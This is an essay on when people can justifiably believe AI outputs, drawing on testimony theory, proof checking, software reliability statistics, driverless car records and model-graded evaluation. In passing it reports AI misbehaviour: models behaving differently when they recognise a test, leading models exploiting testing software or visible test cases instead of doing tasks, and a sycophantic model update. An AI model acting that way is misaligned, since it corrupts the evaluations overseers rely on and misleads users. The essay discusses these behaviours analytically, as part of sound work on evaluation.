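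Goldman could reply that a belief from such a reliable process is justified, whatever kind of knowledge it amounts to. But even a perfect record on the test graphs leaves some doubt, because mathematicians already knew the answers for those graphs, which may have been easier than the ones the theorem depends on. The theorem also requires all 1,834 answers to be right.

In another version of the story, the network reports that one of the graphs cannot be coloured with four colours, and the mathematician confirms this by hand. That would disprove the theorem, and the network's record would no longer matter.

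Something similar has happened with cap sets. A cap set in eight dimensions is a collection of points, each a list of eight numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three different points add up to 0, 3 or 6 in every position. Researchers had a language model write programs for building such sets, ran and scored the programs, and gave earlier ones back to the model to build on. This process eventually found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

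Nobody had to trust the model to accept this result. For any two points in the set, only one other point would bring the sum to zero, so a checker only has to confirm that this point is not in the set. The set has 512 points, which makes 130,816 pairs to check. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly describes a system that produced mathematical objects that a fixed procedure could check.

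A program called a proof checker can check a proof that is far too long for a person to read, provided the proof is written in a suitable formal language. The program confirms that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that each later line follows by a permitted rule, such as modus ponens, which allows a step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". In principle, a person could say at any moment which step the program is checking and which rule it is applying, so the checker is transparent even though the language model is not.

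Duede and Davey conclude that people can know a theorem in this way even if nobody understands how the model found the proof or could ever read it. This knowledge rests on the checker, so a model that failed in 999 of 1,000 attempts would do just as well, apart from the wasted time, as long as it eventually produced a proof that passed.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a sign error

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities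 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

A model's track record could hardly support a proof of 17 million lines. At one error per million lines, the proof would contain about 17 errors, and one could be enough to ruin it. Because the checker tests the proof itself, the model's error rate doesn't matter.

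Some trust is still necessary. The checking program must work correctly, which is easier to establish for a small program with fixed rules than for a language model. People must also confirm that the formal statement that was proved is the Riemann hypothesis, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. Most people who believe the result have not run Lean themselves and take the word of mathematicians who have, which is ordinary human testimony of the kind Burge had in mind.

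A certified proof may also fail to give mathematicians the understanding they want, since few people will learn why the hypothesis is true by reading 17 million lines of code. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* cites William Thurston's view that mathematics depends on creating and communicating understanding, not merely on producing formal arguments.

OpenAI had released a much larger collection of results a few weeks earlier. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), the company posted the papers, all by an unreleased model, on October 6 and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Mathematicians could not have read the other 719 carefully in a day, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is as low as 0.4%.

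The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) found that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could check. That leaves roughly 400 without it. Readers of those papers have to check the argument themselves, wait for someone else to, or rely on the model's record. A checker would normally reject a proof step with a wrong sign, but it would accept a theorem stated with a wrong sign if the proof established that misstated version.

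### Where no proof checker exists

Duede and Davey leave open how far programs like proof checkers could help science outside mathematics. A proof checker works because mathematicians have agreed on axioms and rules that settle whether a proof is correct. Medicine has no comparable axioms or rules for most of its questions, though a program can check parts of an answer.

If the guidance for a drug allows 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, a program can confirm that a child weighing 20 kg may have up to 300 mg. If it has access to the current guidance, it can also confirm that the 15 mg figure matches. It cannot prove that 15 mg per kilogram is safe, because that evidence comes from trials and experience with patients. It also cannot prove that someone typed the child's weight correctly.

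*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes fields an AI system should assert something only when it can supply a certificate that people can inspect and challenge. For a calculated dose, the certificate could be the arithmetic and a link to the guidance. For a diagnosis from a scan, it might be a list of the features that the system took to indicate a tumour. A radiologist could dispute that list, but she would have to weigh evidence to do so, and two competent radiologists might still disagree.

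## Must the user have reasons of their own?

Most chatbot answers come without a certificate, and a user who knows that no person is speaking has probably lost the default right, described by Burge, to believe what one is told. That user therefore needs a reason to believe the answer. Reductionists about testimony think hearers need one whoever is speaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing a statement only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable and no undefeated reason to doubt it. Her positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The view is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing what people say to justification from perception, memory and inference.

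### From Hume to Fricker

David Hume argued in 1748 that people trust witnesses only because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". On his view, when a friend says he has a new puppy, you remember that such reports have mostly turned out to be true and infer that he probably has one. Hume would therefore have a patient judge a doctor's word by its track record, much as a hospital judges a tested system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* recounts Thomas Reid's objection that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, whereas children are the most trusting of all.

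Reductionists worry about gullibility. If hearers needed no positive reasons, someone could be justified in believing an anonymous blog post on an arbitrary website merely because nothing counted against it.

Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody could gather such reasons first-hand. If you check what Alice says by asking Bill, you then have to check Bill by asking Carly, and so on, either forever or until you return to Alice. You could not rely on your own observations instead, because nobody has time to confirm more than a small fraction of what other people say about history, medicine and biology. Coady also found that Hume had relied on other people's observations when describing the evidence for testimony.

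James Van Cleve replies that the number of successful checks matters, not the share of your beliefs you have checked. He has seen the Grand Canyon for himself, and thousands of times he has found beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall where someone told him to look. Pollsters likewise learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand. But a sample has to resemble the group it is drawn from, and the fact that people are right about the fridge is weak evidence that they are right about ancient Greece. Magnus's calibration test of ChatGPT failed for a similar reason.

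Local reductionists require only that the hearer have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Elizabeth Fricker, perhaps their chief defender, thinks testimony covers too many kinds of statement for a general claim about its reliability to be very useful. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026) applies Fricker's 1994 account to chatbots. On that account, a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, mistaken or right. The hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is both sincere and competent to judge.

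DuVall doubts that users can explain a chatbot's answers in this way. A chatbot seems to have no reason to lie or to be honest, it has no face or tone of voice to read, and it replies whether or not it has a good answer. The last point is weaker now that some models decline many questions. Users can also explain why a chatbot is right about an often-repeated fact like Einstein's birthday. Such an explanation is modest mechanism-based evidence, so a follower of Fricker would want chatbot users to know a little about how chatbots work. Other local reductionists might accept a good track record on the same kind of question as enough.

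Critics say that local reductionism asks too much of hearers even when the speaker is human. If you arrive in a foreign country and a stranger says your hotel is three blocks away, you seem justified in believing it, though you know almost nothing about the stranger. Experiments in social psychology add to the worry by suggesting that people are bad at spotting liars from their behaviour. Fricker replies in *Unreliable Testimony* that these experiments are not strong evidence about everyday life, where hearers can also draw on what they know about the speaker. She argues that if knowledge requires reliability, a hearer needs a filter that would stop her believing any falsehood she might easily encounter.

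Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, calculates how much filtering out false answers could help a chatbot user. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are true, and the user judges 90% of both the true and the false ones correctly. She will believe 54 true answers and 4 false ones, so about 93% of her beliefs will be true. If she can only guess, she will believe about 30 true answers and 20 false ones, so 60% of her beliefs will be true, the same as if she had believed everything. Iizuka points out that nobody yet knows whether a chatbot's falsehoods carry the signs that help people notice human ones; fluent wording removes at least one of those signs.

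### Lackey's two requirements

Jennifer Lackey also requires the hearer to have positive reasons, so people often group her with the reductionists. She calls her view dualism because both the speaker and the hearer must contribute something. In *On Testimony*, she tells Marshall that reductionists look only at the hearer's reasons, while their opponents look at the speaker and ask too little of the hearer. Perrine classes her as a non-reductionist in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, because Lackey thinks testimony itself adds something to a belief's standing.

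Lackey uses an example to argue that good reasons are not enough. Suppose a friend who is nearly always right tells you that Carol is a trustworthy authority on wild birds. Carol then tells you that albatrosses have a larger wingspan than condors, which is true. But your friend is wrong about Carol, who is incompetent and insincere, and believes this particular fact out of wishful thinking. You have excellent reasons for believing her, but Lackey denies that your true belief is justified.

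Lackey's example identifies something a user should care about, even if one could reply that you are justified and merely unlucky, like a patient who believes a careful doctor's mistake. Suppose a hospital's testers, who are normally careful, mix up two products and publish an excellent score for one that mostly guesses. A nurse who reads their report has a good reason to believe the product's next answer, but that answer is still a guess.

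### The teacher and the liar

Lackey requires a speaker's statement to be reliable, but not the belief behind it. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who researches evolution for her biology lessons and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher doesn't believe this, but Lackey thinks the pupils come to know it. In another example, a woman mistakes every zebra for an elephant but compulsively tells people that the "elephants" she sees are zebras, so she always reports zebras correctly even though she is trying to deceive.

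Robert Audi doubts that the pupils gain knowledge, because they are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it. One could also say that the school board is the real source of the lesson and the teacher only passes it on. Anyone who found out about the liar would be alarmed and would probably stop asking her about animals. Lackey could answer that only people who have made this discovery have a defeater.

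If Lackey is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs and sincerity does not by itself stop people from learning from it. The teacher resembles the lookup system, because both pass on what competent people have written. The text predictor is more like the liar, whose accuracy does not come from wanting to be right. Her accuracy is also fragile. If an optician corrected her eyesight but her compulsion to lie remained, she would start getting zebras wrong, and someone who knew only her perfect record would have no warning. The text predictor's accuracy has a sturdier basis, but it too can fail without warning when conditions change.

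### The alien's diary

Lackey argues that hearers need reasons of their own, using the example of Sam, who is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. It looks like a diary in English, and its first page reports that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. The report is true and the diary is reliable, but Lackey thinks it would be irrational for Sam to believe the report, because he has no reason to expect the diary to be reliable. For all he knows, aliens routinely deceive their readers, use the word "not" to affirm things, or write "diaries" that people on Earth would call science fiction.

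Some philosophers disagree, and think Sam may believe what he reads. Christopher Green compares Sam to somebody who suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and sees objects through what looks like a window. It could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away, and she has no evidence either way. If she may still believe what she sees, it is unclear why Sam may not believe the diary.

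Perrine agrees with Lackey that Sam does not know what happened to the aliens, but explains this differently. Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong, and knows he has never dealt with an alien before. Together these give him a defeater, so there is no need to require everyone to have positive reasons. Perrine then changes the story so that Sam finds the book without seeing who dropped it, and takes it for a human explorer's diary about tigers in Asia. Perrine thinks Sam can know what he reads in this version.

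Someone who mistakes a chatbot's message for a colleague's is like Sam in Perrine's version. The disagreement between Lackey and Perrine hardly matters for a user who knows that a machine wrote the message. She needs a positive reason either way, to satisfy Lackey's requirement or to overcome the doubt that Perrine describes.

### Testifier or instrument?

Lackey's examples seem to fit chatbots, but she restricts testimony to persons. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds that most theories of testimony do the same, because they assume that a testifier has intentions, can be responsible for what it says, and can be trusted as well as relied on. Fricker, for example, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers who learn an announcement is recorded need not lose their grounds for believing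 it.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates and delivers without direct human involvement and that people experience much like a human's words. Iizuka instead classifies beliefs by how the user takes the output. A user who accepts an answer at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets the answer treats it as an instrument. People usually interpret a clock this way, concluding only that it is about five to two when it shows six seconds past 1:55. A nurse who reads a dose on a screen and thinks "that was probably the dose when they trained this" is likewise interpreting the chatbot's output. On Iizuka's account, the same chatbot can be both testifier and instrument, sometimes within a single conversation.

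Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that revising definitions does little to settle when people should rely on AI. Bell suggests reasoning about a system as if it were a human testifier, the way scientists reason with a model, and checking which similarities and differences matter to the question. For instance, one might ask what would justify a hospital in believing a consultant with the text predictor's record, then account for the fact that a consultant, unlike the predictor, can lose her licence.

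Bell seems right that the label matters less than it appears to, because a leading theory of instruments requires nearly the same things as dualism, Lackey's theory of testimony. According to Iizuka, Ernest Sosa holds that an instrument must be reliable and that its user must have non-arbitrary grounds for assuming it is. If either theory applies to chatbots, a user needs both a reliable system and some reason to think it reliable. The label would matter mainly to someone who hoped to claim Burge's default entitlement, which instruments do not provide.

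### Where a user's reasons come from

Lackey describes three kinds of positive reason. Some concern the context, as when people are less critical at an astronomy lecture than at an astrology lecture. Others concern the type of report, since people are usually right about what they had for dinner and less often right about UFOs. The rest concern the type of speaker, since accountants tend to be reliable about taxes and politicians in mid-campaign tend to be unreliable about their opponents' characters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these reasons only have to be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational, because the statement's own reliability provides the rest of the support.

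An ordinary chatbot user can have reasons of all three kinds. She may be using a product that her hospital supplies, asking about something that many texts cover, and using a model that has served her well before. She has first-hand knowledge only of her own checks, and she will have made few of them. A published evaluation may cover thousands of questions, but she has to take the evaluators' word for the results. She also relies on other people's word for a regulator's approval and, largely, for a developer's reputation. Unless she reads the small print, she may not know which uses the approval covers.

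Nearly all her reasons therefore rest on testimony, and reductionists say that reasons for trust must not ultimately rest on it. They accept a chain of testimony if it ends in something the hearer has observed. A nurse may trust a test report because the hospital pharmacist recommends it, and trust the pharmacist because she has seen the pharmacist catch other people's errors for years. In Lackey's bird example, which has the same structure, your grounds for believing Carol come from a friend's word, and Lackey calls those grounds excellent. Sosa goes further and lists other people's word among the proper grounds for trusting an instrument.

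So the regress need not be vicious, but it can be. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real was reasoning in a circle. Long chains of reasons are also weak. If each of four people in a chain is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. DuVall adds that the companies behind chatbots have interests besides truth, and could choose test questions that make their models look good. A user has more reason to believe a good score from an independent tester than the same score from the company selling the product.

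None of these reasons concerns the particular answer the user is reading. A citation can supply one that does, but *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* argues that a citation alone is not enough. The user must be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim, and to challenge the answer if it doesn't. Two nurses may accept the same correct dose, one because she opened the guidance and found the figure, the other because seeing links reassured her. A study that only counted how often nurses accepted correct answers would give them the same score.

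DuVall accepts that users can have positive reasons to believe a chatbot but thinks Lackey's theory still rules out justified belief, because Lackey also requires a suitable environment. In one of Lackey's examples, Marvin asks Alfred which city they are in, and Alfred correctly replies that it is Smithville. Alfred is the only truthful person in town, so Marvin was lucky to ask him. DuVall argues that chatbot users are in a similar position, because studies have repeatedly found language models unreliable on a wide range of topics.

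The comparison with Smithville seems fair for someone who asks any chatbot any question. It is much less fair for a nurse who uses one tested product for one kind of question, since she would not easily encounter errors about case law or strangers' birthdays. Whether her situation is like Smithville depends on how wide a range of chatbots and questions we count, which is the generality problem again.

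DuVall also finds that a language model could in principle meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert, including a good track record, and still fail as an ordinary testifier. One of DuVall's explanations is that the criteria for expertise concern results, whereas trust in testimony also depends on the process. If two laboratories made equally accurate predictions, but one did careful research and the other consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, most people would trust only the careful one. But they may do so because they expect the toy's luck to run out, in which case they care about the process as evidence of future results.

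### Children and novices

A common objection to requiring reasons is that it excludes children. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check whether her parents are usually right, yet she seems to learn a lot from them. Van Cleve accepts the consequence and says young children's beliefs have only a practical justification. Fricker instead exempts children while they are developing and keeps the requirement for adults.

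Lackey argues that the objection, if it works, also defeats her opponents. They say that a hearer may believe what people tell her as long as she has no undefeated defeaters. A hearer who could never recognise a reason for doubt would meet that condition trivially, so it is meaningful only for hearers who can recognise such reasons. But if infants can't appreciate reasons for believing something, they presumably can't appreciate reasons against it either. Lackey's opponents can reply that a young child lacks evidence rather than ability, since all her checks come from a few people in a very small part of the world.

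That reply also describes an adult who is new to chatbots. He can appreciate reasons but has hardly any about this source. The requirement seems less unfair to him than to an infant, because he can look for a test report or ask someone who knows. He can also decline to act on the chatbot's answer in the meantime, which a child who depends on her parents for everything cannot do.

Sanford Goldberg's suggestion about children may apply to novices too. He argues that a young child can know what adults tell her partly because her parents notice and correct falsehoods, so some of the filtering happens in other people's minds. A hospital can do the same for its patients by testing AI products, rejecting the bad ones and watching for errors in the rest. A patient would then need only a modest reason to trust the hospital, but he would be protected only as well as the hospital tests and monitors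 the products.

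## How much can a track record show?

A hospital that tests AI products for its patients needs to know how much a test can show. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the similar problem of how a layperson can decide between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials and other appraisals of their competence, interests that might bias them, and their track records.

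Goldman has doubts about several of these. A layperson often can't judge the arguments, and an expert who answers quickly and smoothly may only be a practised debater. An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

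Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but checking one seems to require knowledge that a layperson lacks. He replies that a question can be too hard for laypeople at one time and easy at another. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that she knows something other people don't. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether an engineer's repair worked. Luck is an unlikely explanation for repeated success when there were thousands of possible answers.

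Someone who cannot program can still see whether a program written by a chatbot does what they wanted. But for many answers, the outcome doesn't show whether the answer was right. If a chatbot recommends too low a dose and the patient recovers slowly, the patient may never learn that the dose was wrong, and the hospital's records would then count the answer as a success. Testers can avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they already know.

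### What a perfect score shows

Suppose a system answers 1,000 test questions without an error. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails on a share *p* of all questions, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

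The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 questions the bound is 0.299%, or about three errors per thousand. For 1,000,000 questions it is about three errors per million.

The bound means that a system with a higher error rate would make at least one error in such a test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound. Calculating that chance also requires an estimate of how likely different rates were before the test.

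The two medical systems each made ten errors in 1,000 questions, an error rate of 1%. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 0.48% to 1.83%, so the true rate could plausibly be half the observed rate or nearly twice it. Another system that got 985 questions right would not clearly be worse, because its interval, about 0.8% to 2.5%, overlaps theirs.

Researchers often leave such intervals out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that the leading models' scores had bunched together on 29 of them, making small differences hard to interpret.

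### Failures too rare to test for

A thousand questions are enough for a rough estimate of an error rate near 1%, but not for rare, serious errors. Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the text predictor gives a tenfold overdose in fewer than one in a million answers. It would need about three million answers without such an overdose. If a pharmacist took a minute to check each answer, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

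Engineers had already met this problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would therefore need more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

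Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove this limit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose testers repaired faults this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system would now run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, and the rest can be very rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

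Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a spell of perfect running shows to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. Even odds of a billion more hours without failure require a billion hours of observation first. A tester who already has good reason to think the system is reliable can conclude more. But if she tests it for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million, she essentially has to believe before the test that it will run that long without failure.

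So where failures must be extremely rare, most of the confidence has to come from something other than the record. Littlewood and Strigini find that how engineers designed and built the system provides less of it than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all ten products so far, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives an 11/12 (92%) chance that it will succeed on the next. Mathematical proofs help, but they can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product rather than to the product in use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

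Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli point out that this figure depends on the failures being independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones.

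### Miles without a driver

The track record of self-driving cars is strong evidence about one kind of failure and weak evidence about another. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show they are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
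|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

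By September 2026, robotaxis from Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*), a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). Together the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference too large to be luck if the comparison is fair.

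At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, however, one would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet that had killed nobody over that distance would fall just short of the 95% standard.

Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers also takes work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But companies have to report their crashes and not their mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. The researchers also had to adjust for differences between the crashes that companies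 must report and those that human drivers report.

### Where the formula breaks down

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the questions people will ask later. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the text predictor is right about 99% of doses that have stayed the same and 30% of doses that have recently changed. It will score about 99% on a test with no changed doses, but only about 92% on a ward where a tenth of the questions concern changed doses. Waymo's overall figure may also average over cities with different crash rates, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests. An AI model's test results may be unrepresentative even if people later ask identical questions, because the model may behave differently when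 it recognises a test.

Errors must also be independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 100 drugs, with ten questions on each, and the model has either all of a drug's details right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent trials, and a perfect score puts the upper bound on the error rate near 3% instead of 0.3%. Repeating a question doesn't add independent trials either, because a model can make the same error every time, as Tan and colleagues found in 2025.

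A track record describes the version of the system that produced it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, found that it had become sycophantic, and withdrew the update within days. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to the harm such a fault can do, and that only a long period of further running can show that the repair didn't introduce one. Strictly, then, the record has to start again after every update. A developer could object that the old version's record still counts partly in favor of the new one, much as Goldman allows that the students of a proven expert probably share her skills. That seems reasonable for a small change. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and developers of language models don't seem to have one either.

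The test questions must also be new to the system. For *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems. In more than half of cases the model completed the question word for word, which it could hardly have done unless the questions were in its training text, a problem researchers call contamination. It could not do this with problems published after the model's release. A contaminated test may still be informative, since a model that has memorised correct doses will give them, but it can't support a bound on errors about anything the model has not memorised.

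Finally, someone has to score the answers correctly. If graders miss half of all wrong answers, a million answers with no recorded error show only that the true error rate is below about six per million, not three. AI systems can also interfere with the scoring. Ulurmak and Kurban mention a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on leading models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases instead of doing the task. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and observed that fast, cheap computers had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring mattered more than the length of the test.

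### Models that grade models

Few organisations can pay pharmacists for 28 years of marking, so developers often have one language model grade the answers of another. This can lead to a problem that philosophers call bootstrapping.

Jonathan Vogel described the problem in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows although she has no evidence that it works. The gauge is in fact reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then combines these two beliefs and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

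Each step seems to meet Goldman's 1979 conditions for justified belief, since Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and her reasoning are all reliable. Yet she has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, because she never compared it with anything else. Vogel took this as an objection to reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Plausibly, the problem is that the gauge could not have failed Roxanne's test, since even a gauge stuck on "full" would have passed.

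A model that grades its own answers is in much the same position as the gauge. Using a different model helps only if it would object when the first one is wrong. Goldman's discussion of agreement between experts shows how to measure this. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, the followers' agreement adds nothing to his word, because they would have agreed with him anyway. What counts is the ratio

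$$\frac{P(\text{second source agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{second source agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}$$

For a blind follower, this ratio is 1/1. A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, but equally often whether the guru is right or wrong, has a ratio of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1, so their agreement is just as useless.

Suppose an answer from the text predictor has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. A grading model that approves 95% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones is five times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one, so its approval raises the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the grading model learned from the same outdated texts as the predictor, it may also approve 95% of wrong answers, in which case its approval leaves the chance at 80%, however many answers it grades. Ulurmak and Kurban report evidence that models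 favour their own answers when judging. They also warn that grading by models can add uncertainty unless testers anchor it to human judgment or to results on real tasks.

Roxanne could avoid circular reasoning by checking the tank with a dipstick. A hospital can do the equivalent by having pharmacists check the grading model, but checking a random sample of answers would be inefficient. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about two errors, far too few to show how often the grader misses them. The pharmacists could instead write 300 wrong answers and mix them in with right ones. If the grader catches all 300, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for the kinds of error the pharmacists thought of. It could still miss other kinds, such as a dose that was correct until last month.

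## Does learning how the system was built undermine its record?

Suppose a hospital tests the text predictor on 1,000 fresh questions, and pharmacists mark 990 of its answers correct. A doctor on the purchasing committee then reads about how developers train language models. She accepts the score but thinks it should count for nothing, because a system trained to continue text plausibly can only have been right by luck.

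Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the general pattern: something explains why people hold a belief, that thing does not track the truth, and so they are not justified in holding it. The doctor's version applies the pattern to a track record:

1. Training shaped the system's answers, and truth played no part in the training.
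2. So where the answers match the facts, the match is a coincidence.
3. A run of coincidences is no reason to expect another.
4. So the system's record is no reason to believe its next answer.

Step 3 is hard to fault. Someone who has won five times in a row on a fair roulette wheel has no better chance on the sixth spin. If step 2 is also right, a longer test would only produce more coincidences. The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 2.

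People have also used debunking arguments to deny that language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines these arguments critically, but a model's answers could be reliable whether or not it has a mind.

### The boat to Bermuda

The best-known debunking argument of recent years concerns moral belief. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For instance, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors who felt that way left more descendants. Realists about value hold that some things are good or right regardless of anyone's attitudes. Street asks them how natural selection relates to these independent truths.

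If natural selection's influence on our moral beliefs has no relation to moral truth, Street says, forming those beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. It might get there, but only by chance. A realist could answer that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Parents who judged that they should look after their children did so, and more of the children survived as a result, whether or not the judgment was true. This also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many now regard as a mistake.

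Street concludes that realism is wrong, and that what is valuable depends in some way on people's attitudes. We can't answer the doctor's argument that way, because the safe dose of a drug doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is. Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that arguments like Street's work only if there are objective truths that beliefs can fail to match, a condition that drug doses fit better than morality does.

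In other ways, though, the comparison supports trusting the chatbot. Street argues that people can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, which is like sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. But a pharmacist can check a chatbot's dose against official guidance, which doesn't depend on the chatbot. If a drifting boat had reached Bermuda on 990 of 1,000 voyages, and the crew could see the island each time, they would conclude that the currents run to Bermuda. The lack of an independent check remains a serious worry when a chatbot gives moral advice, or when the model grading its answers learned from the same texts.

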